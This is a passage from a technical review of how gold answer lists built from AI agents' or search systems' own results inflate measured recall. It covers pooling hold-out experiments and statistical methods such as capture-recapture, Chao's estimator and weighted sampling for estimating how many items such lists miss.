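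Coverage is a quarter of the benchmark's overall score, so losing 2.5 points of coverage lowers a system's overall score by only about 0.6 points. But these figures are changes from each system's own earlier score. As in the semiconductor example, a held-out system may fall behind the remaining contributors by more than the points it loses. Any system released after June 2025, when Bragg and colleagues finished collecting the ten answers, is always in the held-out position.

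The result may not carry over directly to lists of companies or papers. An answer point is a description, and the LLM also noted specific details that went with it. A system might therefore score well on a point partly because the answer key uses wording from that system's own answer. A company's name varies much less in wording, so contributing to a list of names could give a smaller advantage.

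Bragg and colleagues don't know why the loss varied between systems. One possibility is that OpenAI's and Perplexity's answers mostly made points that other systems also made. Holding out either system would then cause little loss, even if all ten answers lacked the same important points.

### Search models removed by family

In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2026) pooled the top 100 results from 11 search systems on four datasets and had GPT-4.1 judge every document. One system used BM25, five used different embedding models, and five were hybrids that combined an embedding model with BM25. To remove a whole family of models from the pool, they treated the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. They did this for each of the five embedding models and for BM25.

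| Dataset | Pairs of systems that changed order | Largest loss in nDCG for the top ten results (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (research papers on Covid-19) | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (questions about finance) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 0 | 0.008 |

Nelson and colleagues attribute the negligible effect on Natural Questions to greater overlap between the families' results. If several families retrieve the same documents, most of the documents that one family retrieved stay on the list when that family is removed.

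The families also overlap by design, since all five hybrids include BM25. A document that BM25 alone would have found can stay in the pool because a hybrid returned it too. Families with nothing in common would probably have lost more.

Nelson and colleagues recommend judging every document a new system retrieves that is not already in the pool. In their tests, this eliminated all 19 changes in order. That result was guaranteed, because the pool then included the documents retrieved by every system. The new system is no longer at a disadvantage, but the pool still lacks any documents that none of the systems retrieved.

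### One image model as the only proposer

These experiments remove one contributor from many. *ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also reports the opposite experiment, which keeps only one contributor. This is closer to a gold list that a single AI agent wrote.

The researchers started from MS-COCO, a collection of photos with captions written by people. The original benchmark counts a caption as correct only for the photo it was written for, although a caption about a man swinging a tennis racket might fit dozens of photos. To find the missing matches, they had five image-text models each propose the five best matches for each of about 1,300 captions and 1,300 photos. Crowdworkers checked 43,200 of the proposed pairs and accepted about half. After the researchers added matches from an earlier project, each caption had on average 8.5 correct photos instead of one.

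Chun and colleagues then rebuilt the list using only the matches one model had proposed, and graded all five models against it. The table shows R-precision for finding photos that fit a caption. If the list has eight photos for a caption, R-precision is the share of the model's top eight results that are on the list. R-precision is also the model's recall, because the model returns as many photos as the list contains for that caption. Partial matches earn half credit.

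| Who proposed the list | PVSE's score | VSRN's score | PCME's score | ViLT's score | CLIP's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVSE alone | **53.5** | 41.8 | 42.9 | 34.0 | 31.0 |
| VSRN alone | 39.4 | **55.9** | 39.9 | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| PCME alone | 42.1 | 41.6 | **54.8** | 33.9 | 31.9 |
| ViLT alone | 30.1 | 33.8 | 31.8 | **45.5** | 29.6 |
| CLIP alone | 31.3 | 35.9 | 33.8 | 37.0 | **39.6** |
| All five models | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.1 | 35.8 | 32.1 |

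Every model ranked first on its own list, including CLIP, which ranked last on the combined list. Each model scored 9 to 18 points higher on its own list than its average on the other four models' lists. Crowdworkers had checked the matches on every list, but this did not prevent the advantage. The gap is larger than the six points that Berzak and colleagues' parsers gained when graded against human-corrected versions of their own output, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

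Banning the proposer from the leaderboard would not have made the remaining rankings reliable. On CLIP's list, ViLT scored higher than VSRN, PCME and PVSE, but on the combined list it trailed all three by at least 6 points. PVSE and PCME, the pair with the most similar search results, each did better on the other's list than on any of the remaining three lists. The covariance formula predicts this pattern for systems that tend to find the same items.

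A second measure, which considers only whether a model's top result is on the list, separates the proposer's gain from the other models' losses. PVSE scored almost the same on its own list (76.5) as on the combined list (76.6), because people had checked its top results for both. The other four models scored about 12 points lower on PVSE's list than on the combined one, because many of their correct top results were missing. On this measure, PVSE led on its own list only because the other models' scores fell. Its R-precision, by contrast, rose from 42.1 on the combined list to 53.5 on its own.

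Lists from more proposers came closer to the combined list, so Chun and colleagues recommend using several proposers. However, the combined list may itself favour the models that built it. BLIP, which proposed no matches for the list, ranked the right match first 73% of the time on the original MS-COCO pairs, compared with 47% for VSRN and 40% for PCME, which were both proposers. On the new benchmark's main measure, VSRN (42.3) and PCME (41.7) scored above BLIP (40.5).

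Chun and colleagues argue that the original benchmark overrated some models because it scored only the top result and lacked most of the correct matches. That is probably part of the explanation, but VSRN and PCME also benefited because the list included matches they had found. Regrading all three models without the matches that only VSRN or only PCME found would show how large that benefit was.

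### Why studies of search engines disagree

Search researchers have used the hold-out test for much longer, and they seem to disagree about whether pools are fair. Zobel found that early TREC collections compared systems reliably, although they probably overestimated recall. When he removed the relevant documents that only one system had found, that system's score fell by an average of only 0.5% in one collection and 2.2% in another. NIST, the standards institute that runs TREC, adds in its summary of the study that further relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems but concentrated in certain queries. If every system misses credit for a similar number of documents, the ranking can be right even though the pool is incomplete.

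Buckley and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion about larger collections. They studied AQUAINT, a 2005 TREC collection with about a million news articles and 50 queries. Its pool looked promising because it drew on 50 varied system outputs, some involving human searchers. One output came from Chris Buckley's own system, which chose its search words from documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same queries in an older collection.

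Buckley's system performed only slightly better than the median, but it contributed 405 relevant documents that none of the other 49 outputs had supplied. Without those documents on the list, its score fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202. The next largest loss was 12%, and no other system lost more than 8%.

The 405 documents that only Buckley's system had found showed that the rest of the pool had too few relevant documents without the words in a query's title. Most systems rank documents that contain those words higher. A larger collection has more of these documents, so they fill the top results and push out relevant documents that use other words. On average, a title word appeared in 72% of AQUAINT's known relevant documents, compared with 59% for the same queries in an older collection half the size. Among the 405 documents, the figure was 53%.

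The table gives the average hold-out loss for AQUAINT and three other collections.

| Collection | Documents | Results pooled per system | Share of pool judged relevant | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 (1999) | 0.5 million | Top 100 | 5% | 0.8% |
| AQUAINT (2005) | 1 million | Top 55 | 17% | 3.2% |
| Terabyte track, 2004 | 25 million | Top 85 | 18% | 9.6% |
| Terabyte track, 2005 | 25 million | Top 100 | 23% | 3.9% |

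A high share of relevant documents among those judged can mean that pooling stopped while systems were still finding many relevant ones, but it isn't a dependable warning sign. Voorhees reports that almost three-quarters of the documents judged for some TREC-COVID queries were relevant, and stability tests still showed no problem with the collection.

Yilmaz and colleagues tested whether pools built from one type of system can be used to rank another type. They used systems from a 2019 TREC track that had pooled the top ten results for each of 43 queries. In each of ten trials, they built a pool from a random half of the traditional systems, such as those based on BM25, and used it to rank the remaining traditional systems and all the neural ones. They compared this ranking with the one from the track's full pool, then repeated the procedure with pools built from half of the neural systems.

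When the systems searched for whole documents and the researchers scored them by nDCG, the traditional pools put about 16% of pairs in the wrong order and the neural pools put 7% in the wrong order. On a measure that depends only on the position of the first relevant result, the traditional pools got about 60% of pairs wrong, which is worse than guessing, and the neural pools got 8% wrong.

Part of this difference may come from the number of contributors. The track had 11 traditional systems and 27 neural ones, so the neural pools drew on more than twice as many. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger and more varied set of traditional systems might have produced better pools.

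Voorhees and colleagues then tested the same concern on TREC-8, which predates neural search by many years. They ran three neural systems and two versions of BM25 on the old queries, and added 52 outputs from 1999 that had never contributed to the pool. Their top 50 results included 3,842 documents that nobody had judged. Assessors found only 158 of them relevant. Adding these to the list changed the order of fewer than 1% of pairs among 134 system outputs.

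#### What made some pools fairer

These results are compatible because the researchers tested pools of very different quality. TREC-8's organisers took the top 100 results from 71 outputs, while Yilmaz and colleagues' traditional pools contained the top ten from about five. Voorhees and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this difference. AQUAINT shows that variety alone isn't enough, because its contributors were unusually diverse but its pool was shallow for the collection's size.

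In TREC-8, 1,131 of the 4,728 known relevant documents entered the pool only through outputs that involved human intervention, which ranged from small changes to a query to extensive searching. These additions left fewer relevant documents outside the pool for later systems to find.

The neural systems in the two studies also differed. Those in the 2019 track had plenty of training data for the task and took the top ten places. Voorhees and colleagues used models trained on a different dataset, and two of the three scored below BM25. Better-adapted models might have found more unjudged documents in TREC-8, but Voorhees and colleagues doubt that such models would have found enough to change the ranking much.

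A list that one or two search agents compile from the web is more like the shallow pools than TREC-8, because the web is far larger than any of these collections and the contributors are fewer and less varied.

Relying heavily on the most productive contributor can make the list more biased. For a 2017 collection, TREC's organisers tried a method that favours whichever system has been supplying the most relevant documents. In a later test of this method with a small judging budget, one query had 324 known relevant documents, and a single system had 98 of them in its top 100 results. The method drew so heavily on that system that a third of the relevant documents on the resulting list came from it, and relevant documents found by other systems were left out. Voorhees concludes that builders should aim for an unbiased set of relevant documents, even if it is smaller. Relying on the strongest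 available agent to propose a gold list could introduce the same bias.

### Omissions that all contributors share

The hold-out test measures an advantage over other contributors. An item that no contributor found is missing from both the full and shortened lists, so it can't affect the comparison. A large loss is evidence of a problem, but a small loss can mean either that the list is nearly complete or that all the contributors missed the same items.

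In the earlier version of the semiconductor example where no agent can find 20 of the companies, measured recall stays more than 15 points too high no matter how many agents propose companies for the list. If ten agents contribute, building the list without any one of them changes that agent's measured recall by less than a tenth of a point, because the others have found almost everything it found.

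In the 2005 terabyte collection, the hold-out test seems to have missed a bias that the contributing systems shared. The average hold-out loss was only 3.9%, although the collection had 25 million web pages and the pool could cover only a tiny part of them. Buckley and colleagues explain that the contributing systems all favoured pages containing the words in the query's title, so the list had the same bias. On average, a title word appeared in 90% of the known relevant pages. The collection could be used to compare systems of this kind fairly, but it would probably have penalised a system that searched differently.

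The following year, the terabyte track's organisers judged a deep random sample as well as the usual pool. *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2007) reports that the systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool.

A contributor that searches differently can find items that the other contributors all missed, as Buckley's system did for AQUAINT. In the original semiconductor example, where every company has some chance of being found, suppose the even agent replaces one of the three typical proposers. The list grows from 79 companies to 91, and a typical proposer's measured recall falls from 78% to 68%, much closer to its true recall of 62%. In a hold-out test, the even agent would lose 7 points, a clear sign that the other two proposers had missed many companies.

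Rankings can also stay nearly the same when a list loses many items. Voorhees and colleagues removed the 1,131 relevant documents that only human intervention had added to the TREC-8 list. They tried to replace them with documents found by automatic systems, including the three neural ones, but recovered fewer than 100. The list was then about a fifth shorter, but the order changed for only about 1% of pairs of systems. The automatic systems had mostly not retrieved the lost documents, so their scores hardly changed. If people had never taken part, a hold-out test on the automatic systems could not have revealed that those documents existed.

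Nelson and colleagues' results for TREC-COVID suggest that the test can miss substantial inflation. Holding out a family lowered nDCG by at most 0.055. But the systems' recall in their top 100 results was on average 2.6 times as high against the pool's own list as against the human experts' list. The experts had judged 66,336 documents, while the pool contained only 18,870 and left out relevant papers that all 11 systems ranked below their top 100.

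Differences between GPT-4.1's judgments and the experts' could account for some of that gap, but probably not most of it, because the average nDCG of the systems' top ten results was almost the same with either set of judgments. On the other three datasets, recall was lower on the pool's list because the human lists had only one to three relevant documents per query and GPT-4.1 accepted many more. On TREC-COVID, the pool's list raised recall by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 for all 11 systems, so comparing the systems with one another would not have revealed the problem.

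## Estimating how many items the list still lacks

Correcting an inflated recall figure requires an estimate of how many correct items the gold list lacks. PaperFindingBench multiplies the number of papers found by a preset factor. Other methods use the overlap between searches, or a sample of candidates that nobody proposed, to estimate how many items are missing.

### Capture-recapture

A biologist can estimate how many fish live in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, give an example with 18 fish. The biologist marks 7, and 40% of the second catch turn out to be marked. If the 7 marked fish are also 40% of the population, the pond holds 7/0.4, or 17.5 fish. Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions From Searches*, trace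 the method to an 1896 study of fish in Denmark's Limfjord and note that it works for any search by two or more people or agents.

If two searches find n1 and n2 correct items, with m in common, the formula is:

estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

The estimate assumes that items found by one search are no more likely than the rest to be found by the second. Two typical agents from the semiconductor example violate this assumption because both are more likely to find easy companies. Each finds 62 companies, with 50.2 in common, so the estimated total is 62 × 62 / 50.2, or about 77. Their combined list has 74, which suggests that only 3 are missing, but 26 are.

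With an estimated total of 77, each agent's recall appears to be 81%, the same score it would get if the other agent's finds were the gold list. These two figures always match, because n1 divided by the estimated total equals m / n2, which is the first agent's recall on the second agent's list. Capture-recapture with two similar agents therefore repeats the circular measurement it was supposed to correct.

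Writing r1 and r2 for the two searches' true recall, and Cov for the covariance of their finds, the general rule is:

estimated total = true total × r1r2 / (r1r2 + Cov)

Positive dependence makes the total look too small, and negative dependence makes it look too large.

Only one of the two searches has to be free of the bias toward easy items. Suppose the second search finds each company with probability 0.3, whether it is easy or hard. On average it finds 30 companies, including 18.6 of the typical agent's 62, so the estimate is 62 × 30 / 18.6, or 100. This is the right total, even though the search finds less than half as many companies as a second typical agent would. The estimate for a single question would typically be off by about 12 in either direction, but these errors mostly cancel over many questions.

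Such a search is hard to arrange. With a complete company register, people could check every company whose registration number ends in 1, 2 or 3, which would find about 30% of the qualifying companies, however obscure they are. Switching to another language model doesn't guarantee that obscure companies are as likely to be found as well-known ones. Razniewski and colleagues also warn that the method fails if someone draws the samples from the database itself, so the second search has to look beyond what the first one collected. An agent that searched only the pages behind the existing list would find only listed companies, and the formula would wrongly give an estimate of zero missing companies.

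Errors in the data can push the estimate the other way. If people don't remove wrong entries or match different names for the same company, the overlap looks too small and the estimated total is too large.

### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao developed an estimator for several searches. Let S be the number of different items found, T the number of searches, Q1 the number of items that exactly one search found, and Q2 the number that exactly two found. Then:

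estimated total = S + ((T − 1) / T) × Q1² / (2 × Q2)

Items found only once suggest that others remain unfound, and items found twice suggest that the searches are starting to return the same items. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, explain why the estimate is a lower bound. Items that no search found are presumably at least as hard to find as items that one search found. Treating the two groups as equally hard to find gives the smallest number of missing items that fits the counts. The formal proof allows each item its own probability of being found, so the bound holds even when some companies are easier to find than others.

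When two searches are the same size, Chao's formula gives the same answer as n1 × n2 / m, so 77 companies is still a useful minimum, apart from random error.

More searches can bring the bound closer to the truth. Three typical agents find 79 companies between them, and Chao's formula gives an estimate of 85. Nine find 95, and the estimate is 100, the correct total. Chao and Colwell show that the formula is nearly unbiased when the hardest items are all about equally hard to find, however much the others vary. The example meets this condition because an agent finds each hard company with the same probability, 0.2. In the version where no agent can find 20 of the companies, nine agents find about 80 and the estimate also stays at 80, because items that no search can find don't affect Q1 or Q2. Real data are often closer to this version. *A more reliable species richness estimator based on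 the Gamma–Poisson model* notes that estimates of this type are often considerably too low when samples are small or species differ greatly in how easy they are to detect.

The formula also treats the searches as interchangeable, so one exceptionally thorough search can make the estimate too high. *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results* (2015) reports simulations in which adding a source that supplied all 100 items at once made Chao-type estimates far too large. In the semiconductor example, if a searcher who finds all 100 companies joins two typical agents, the formula gives about 110. A gold list built by several weak agents and one much stronger one could therefore be missing fewer items than the formula's supposed minimum.

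### Literature reviews and crowdsourced lists

Medical researchers have used capture-recapture to judge whether their literature searches were complete. Spoor, Airey and colleagues looked for clinical trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine* in two separate searches, one through the Medline database and one by hand (*Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, 1996). They estimated that there were 160 trials in total and that both searches had missed 2 of them (95% confidence interval 0 to 6).

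The assumption of independence was fairly plausible in this case, because Medline missed trials through poor indexing or uninformative abstracts, while the people reading the journal missed them through human error. Two database searches are more likely to share weaknesses. Ewald et al. (2022) examined 265 references that databases had indexed but searches had not found. Of these missed references, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of those the searches found, and more of them were published before 1991. Any search that relies on words in abstracts will have trouble with papers without abstracts.

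Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, show how much an additional source can change the estimate. In their search for articles on the quality of trauma care, two medical databases, MEDLINE and Embase, supplied 174 articles that merited a full reading, and the estimated total was 186 (confidence interval 180 to 194). A third database, CINAHL, then supplied another 12. That brought the count to the estimated total of 186, but the new estimate was 236 (211 to 284). CINAHL specialises in nursing and allied health, so it may have contained articles that the other two tend to miss together. The original confidence interval did not account for this because it covered only random error.

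For the 40 articles included in the final review, the estimate rose only from 42 to 43. Stelfox and colleagues conclude that the method works for such reviews, and suggest stopping a search once it has found, say, 80% of the estimated total. Kastner, Straus and colleagues had earlier tested the same idea on a review that had 42 articles at the full-text stage, and estimated a total of 49. They wanted more studies before anyone relied on the method as a stopping rule. If the searches miss the same articles, such a rule stops them too early.

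With three or more searches, researchers can fit models that allow for dependence between particular pairs of searches. Two searches provide only three counts (items found by the first alone, the second alone and both), too few to estimate both the dependence and the total. Even with more searches, the estimate depends on which terms the model includes. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two reviews that Rücker and colleagues analysed with a manually selected model and with an automated method for choosing terms. In the first review, the estimated number of missing articles was 82 with the manual model and 127 with the automated one. In the second, the estimates were 140 and 188.

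None of these reviews had a known total to compare with the estimate. Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012), in *Getting It All from the Crowd*, had known totals for two of the lists they asked paid crowdworkers to compile, one item at a time:

- For the 50 US states, Chao's estimators were stable and close to the truth after about 150 answers. Collecting all the states took 225 answers on average.
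- For the 192 members of the United Nations, the estimates were good on average but varied considerably between runs. They were too high when a few prolific workers supplied most of the answers.
- For ice cream flavours, which have no official total, the estimate never settled. After 2,000 answers, the next 100 still brought in 12 new flavours.

Results for volunteer-built databases are similarly mixed. Luggen et al. (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, treated edits to Wikidata as repeated observations of the items in a class. Razniewski and colleagues report that the estimates converged on the true total for five of the eight classes tested. These methods seem to work best on well-defined sets, for which a published total often already exists. The set of semiconductor companies with a presence in Southeast Asia is probably less well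 defined, like the set of ice cream flavours.

### Checking candidates that nobody proposed

Random sampling doesn't depend on how searches overlap. Suppose list builders have a directory with 10,000 companies that no agent or person proposed. They draw 300 at random, research each one and find that none qualifies. If 1% of the 10,000 qualified, a sample of 300 would contain no qualifying companies only about 5% of the time. The builders can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 100 of the 10,000 qualify. (In general, a sample of n with no hits gives an upper limit of about 3/n.)

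That limit is valid regardless of which companies the agents overlook, but it isn't very informative for a gold list of 74 companies, which could be complete or could contain fewer than half of the correct answers. If the 26 companies missing from the two typical agents' combined list are all in the directory, the sample has a 45% chance of containing none of them. Lowering the limit from 100 to 10 would take about 2,600 checks with no hits.

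Sampling is even less useful for rarer items. *BrowseComp-Plus* has about 100,000 pages and an average of six listed evidence pages per question. If a question had six more evidence pages that nobody had labelled, a random sample of 300 pages would have less than a 2% chance of including any of them.

The open web doesn't even have a directory to draw from. Builders could use stock exchange listings for the semiconductor question, but the result would apply only to listed companies. Privately owned suppliers could never be selected, so no number of checks could show how many of them are missing.

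#### Samples of discarded documents

Lawyers face a similar problem when they have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of perhaps a million emails. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, and lawyers read the likeliest ones and discard the rest. To estimate how many relevant documents they missed, they can run an elusion test, in which they check a random sample of the discards. If 15 of 1,500 sampled documents are relevant, then about 1% of all the discards are likely to be relevant. Even that low rate means the lawyers missed about 9,000 relevant documents if they discarded 900,000. If they found 9,000 relevant documents among those they read, their recall, the share of all relevant documents they found, would be about 50%.

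*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) estimates recall by sampling both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents. Sampling the retrieved documents accounts for irrelevant ones among them. Because recall is a ratio, the estimate is somewhat biased even if both samples are random.

The candidates rejected for a gold list contain only items the proposers found, unlike a legal team's discards, which contain everything in the collection that the team didn't select. Pan and colleagues' audit for *ScholarQuest* was also limited to what the proposers had found.

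*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an alternative that takes less work because it needs no sample of the discards. The ranking software gives each unread document a probability of being relevant, and the sum of these probabilities estimates how many relevant documents remain. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. For example, a fifth of the documents given a probability of 0.2 should be relevant. This rarely holds exactly. A model that overlooks obscure companies would probably also give them low probabilities, which would make the sum too small.

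### Sampling likely candidates more heavily

Weighted sampling uses a fixed number of checks more efficiently. Builders give promising candidates a higher chance of selection and record each candidate's chance. A checked candidate that qualifies and had a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten. The sum of these counts is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which gives the correct total on average as long as every candidate has some chance of selection.

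Suppose 500 of the 10,000 unproposed companies look promising, perhaps because their descriptions mention chips, and 20 of the 26 missing companies are among them. The builders check 250 of the 500 and find about 10 that qualify, each counting as 2, for an estimate of 20. They spend the other 50 checks on the remaining 9,500 companies, which include 6 that qualify. They will usually find none of the 6, so their total will be slightly too low. About 3% of the time they will find one, which will add 190 to the estimate. The method is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off if the builders' idea of a promising company resembles the agents'.

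Li and Kanoulas (2017), in *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation*, tested a weighted sampling method on TREC collections. The method favours documents ranked highly by the best systems, and updates its estimate of which systems are best after each round of judgments. With a tenth of the original judgments for TREC-5, its estimates of the systems' scores had almost no bias, while methods that simply picked the documents most likely to be relevant gave biased scores. With only a few percent of the judgments, however, the sampling estimates varied so much that the simpler methods did better.

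Li and Kanoulas sampled from TREC's pools and treated the full set of pool judgments as the truth. Their method can evaluate a pool with fewer judgments, but it could not select documents outside the pool, so it can't correct for relevant documents that every system missed.

Knowing the selection probabilities is important because a larger sample doesn't fix an unknown bias. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) estimated users' average satisfaction with AI responses from samples that slightly over-represented responses the users had rejected. Although the correlation between a response's outcome and its selection was only 0.029, the error persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Known probabilities also make judgments reusable. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of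 Ranking Functions* (2016) shows how to reweight old judgments to evaluate new systems.

#### Reading a few documents in full

In *Importance sampling for unbiased on-demand evaluation of knowledge base population*, Chaganty, Paranjape and colleagues found a way to measure what a whole pool lacks. They evaluated systems that extract facts about people and organisations from a fixed collection of documents. They split each system's recall into two factors: the share of all facts that the pool contains, and the share of the pool's facts that the system found. If the pool contains 40% of the facts and a system found half of those, its recall is 20%.

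To estimate the first factor, the researchers had crowdworkers read randomly chosen documents and record every fact, whether or not any system had extracted it. They then counted how many of these facts were in the pool. This is much more productive than checking random candidates, because each document contained about nine facts. The researchers estimated the second factor from weighted samples of the systems' outputs.

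Finding a fact by reading still costs more than checking one a system has proposed, at about $1.60 compared with $0.18. Annotating a typical collection of 90,000 documents in full would cost at least $1.35 million. In a trial with 15,000 news articles, Chaganty and colleagues annotated 100 in full for about $2,000 and spent about $150 more on each of the three systems they evaluated.

The three systems' recall was 6%, 8% and 10%, compared with 11%, 18% and 27% in the official evaluation, which used a pool and a time-limited manual search. The systems ranked in the same order both times. The official evaluation's use of a chosen set of people and organisations may explain some of the difference, but Chaganty and colleagues attribute the lower recall to the full annotation. Their figures may still be too high, because the crowdworkers also missed things. On ten documents, a majority vote of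 three workers identified only 78% of the names and other mentions that experts had marked.

### What each method can establish

| Method | Main assumption | Main cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | The two searches' finds are unrelated | A second search | The total if the assumption holds, and too low a total if both searches favour easy items |
| Chao's estimator | The searches are independent and equally thorough | Several searches | A minimum total, and so a maximum recall |
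| Random sample of unproposed candidates | A complete list of candidates exists | Often thousands of checks per question | A maximum number of missing items |
| Sum of a model's probabilities | The probabilities are accurate | Almost nothing once the model exists | An estimate that may share the model's blind spots |
| Weighted sample | Every candidate has a known chance of selection | Fewer checks than a plain random sample | The total among those candidates, with large errors if unlikely ones qualify |
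| Full reading of random documents | The collection is fixed and readers miss little | About $15 per document for Chaganty and colleagues | The share of the collection's items that the pool contains |

Chao's estimator gives an upper limit on recall and random sampling gives a lower one, so builders can combine them to get a range. The two typical agents' combined list has 74 companies, and Chao's minimum total is 77, so each agent's recall is at most 81%. If 300 random checks among the 10,000 other companies find nothing, up to about 100 could be missing, so recall is at least 36%. The true figure is 62%. Checking 3,000 companies instead, all for a single question, would typically find about 8 of the 26 missing ones and narrow the range to roughly 54% to 73%.

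## Building and reporting lists that depend less on the graded agents

The error in measured recall is Cov(a, g) / E[g], where a marks whether the graded agent finds an item and g marks whether the item is on the gold list. Builders can lower the covariance by choosing items in a way that depends little on how easily agents find them. They can also make the list more complete, which raises E[g] and brings the covariance to zero once nothing is missing. Without the true set, they can't calculate either quantity, so they have to judge a remedy by how it selects items.

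### Official registers and databases

An official register lists a company whether or not a search engine ranks its website well. If the register covers the whole true set, measured recall is exact. If its gaps are unrelated to how hard companies are to find, the covariance is zero and measured recall is still right on average. Registers also save work, because a program that can read one can compute the answers to hundreds of questions. *FlyAOC* (2026) similarly grades agents on the share of a scientific knowledge base's fruit fly gene annotations that they recover.

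Structured sources have gaps too. *CMASS* (2026), a suite of tests for search agents, includes an audit of questions from existing benchmarks. One question asks how many of Louisa May Alcott's siblings had Anna Alcott Pratt as a sibling. The gold answer is two because the source set lists only sisters, but another document records a brother who lived for two days. A second question asks for NBA draftees born in the first week of August who exceeded 15 points a game in a season. The gold list omits Sasha Vezenkov, who did so in the EuroLeague. Such gaps inflate recall if agents tend to miss the same items. For example, agents would probably miss the privately owned chip suppliers that stock exchange listings leave out.

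Filtering a database with language models can make the gold list depend on the graded agents again. For *QO-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues filtered 1,376 database events with a panel of three language models that had to agree, which left 614. Many of the rejected events may have had no supporting news article, and an event needed only one of its roughly 19 candidate articles to pass. However, one of the judges, Qwen3.6-27B, also writes the answers for most of the graded systems. It also extracts the events for the system that builds its own database. Half of the misses that Zhang and colleagues examined in that system were events the model left out because an article mentioned them only briefly. If the model also rejects brief mentions as a judge, those events never reach the gold list.

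Requiring judges to be unanimous can make this worse. Suppose a register contains all 100 semiconductor companies, and builders ask language-model judges to confirm each one from web evidence. Each judge confirms an easy company with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The typical agent finds easy and hard companies with the same probabilities, and its true recall is 62%.

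| Rule for keeping a company | Companies kept | Share that are hard | Typical agent's measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three judges confirms it | 79 | 25% | 73% |
| A single judge confirms it | 62 | 13% | 81% |
| Two of three judges confirm it | 62 | 7% | 85% |
| All three judges confirm it | 44 | 1% | 89% |

The most lenient rule would let in more wrong entries, but people can find and remove those. Nobody sees the hard companies that a strict panel has dropped unless someone audits the rejections.

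Dependence also returns if the gold list and the graded system draw on the same database. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) tests a system on questions generated from a graph that a language model helped extract from registry notices. The system answers by querying the same graph. If the extraction missed a person, that person is missing from both the gold answers and the system's answers. The researchers therefore describe the benchmark as a test of retrieval from the graph, and say they have not shown that the graph captures the whole registry.

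*A Symbolic-Neural Framework for Context-Aware Evidence Extraction from Mobile SQLite Databases* (2026) follows a safer rule. A fixed program drafted the gold entries from phone databases, and the researchers used only those databases, never a model's output, to add missing entries.

### People who search first

Having people search before they see any AI proposals can also lower the covariance. The main drawback is the time it takes. Wong and colleagues measured 2.33 hours per question for *WideSearch*, and at that rate one pass over 200 questions takes about 470 hours.

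That time is largely wasted if people search the way agents do. In the semiconductor example, the typical agent scored 83% on the skewed human seed, slightly more than on a list from an AI proposer. *WideSearch* may have this problem, because its rules require all the needed information to be reachable through standard search engines. But Wong and colleagues also had annotators record the keywords of each query and the number of pages they consulted. Comparing those keywords with agents' queries would take little effort and would show how differently people and agents searched. Builders who want more independence could ask annotators to consult trade associations or people who read Japanese company filings.

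Benchmark builders can also reuse lists that scientists compiled for their own purposes. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026) uses about 21,000 queries to grade systems on finding the datasets that a published paper cited. The researchers acknowledge that this penalises systems for returning relevant datasets the paper didn't cite. Scientists probably cite well-known datasets more often than obscure ones, so if agents also favour well-known datasets, recall will be too high even though no AI chose the gold items.

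### Proposers that search differently

Adding proposers raises E[g], and also lowers the covariance if the proposers find different kinds of items. A new typical agent scores 73% on a list from three typical proposers. Replacing one of those proposers with the even agent, which finds easy and hard companies equally often, lowers the new agent's score to 66%. Using a different search index or method is more likely to add new kinds of items than using a model from a different developer.

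Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues looked for errors in the gold lists of *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), which has 500 questions about a fictional company with about 500,000 documents. They searched with BM25 keyword matching, an embedding model, and an agent that explores the files with shell commands. On questions about a single project, BM25 found about two-thirds of the gold documents and the agent found 43%. On questions that require every relevant document, the agent found 59% and BM25 found 46.5%. The methods evidently have different strengths, though there were only 40 questions of the first type and 20 of the second.

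When this check led to a correction, Sun and colleagues replaced the question with a spare. For the remaining questions, the three methods found no document missing from the gold list, either because the list was complete or because all three missed the same document. These methods are also the benchmark's baselines, which may give them an advantage over new systems that search differently.

### Barring proposers or grading them separately

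Barring a proposer's model family from the leaderboard keeps agents from being graded against their own finds. It doesn't remove the covariance between the proposer and the remaining agents, which can still distort their ranking, as it did in Chun and colleagues' experiment with image models. Benchmarks rarely, if ever, impose such a ban, perhaps because the strongest proposers are also the agents whose scores readers most want to see.

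Grading a proposer on a list built without its unique finds keeps it on the leaderboard and takes almost no work if builders know which proposer found each item. But the agents being compared need to be graded on the same list. With three typical proposers, removing one proposer's unique finds lowers its score from 78% to 76%, still above the 73% an equally good newcomer scores on the full list. The proposer keeps an advantage because a list from two proposers is shorter and easier than a list from three.

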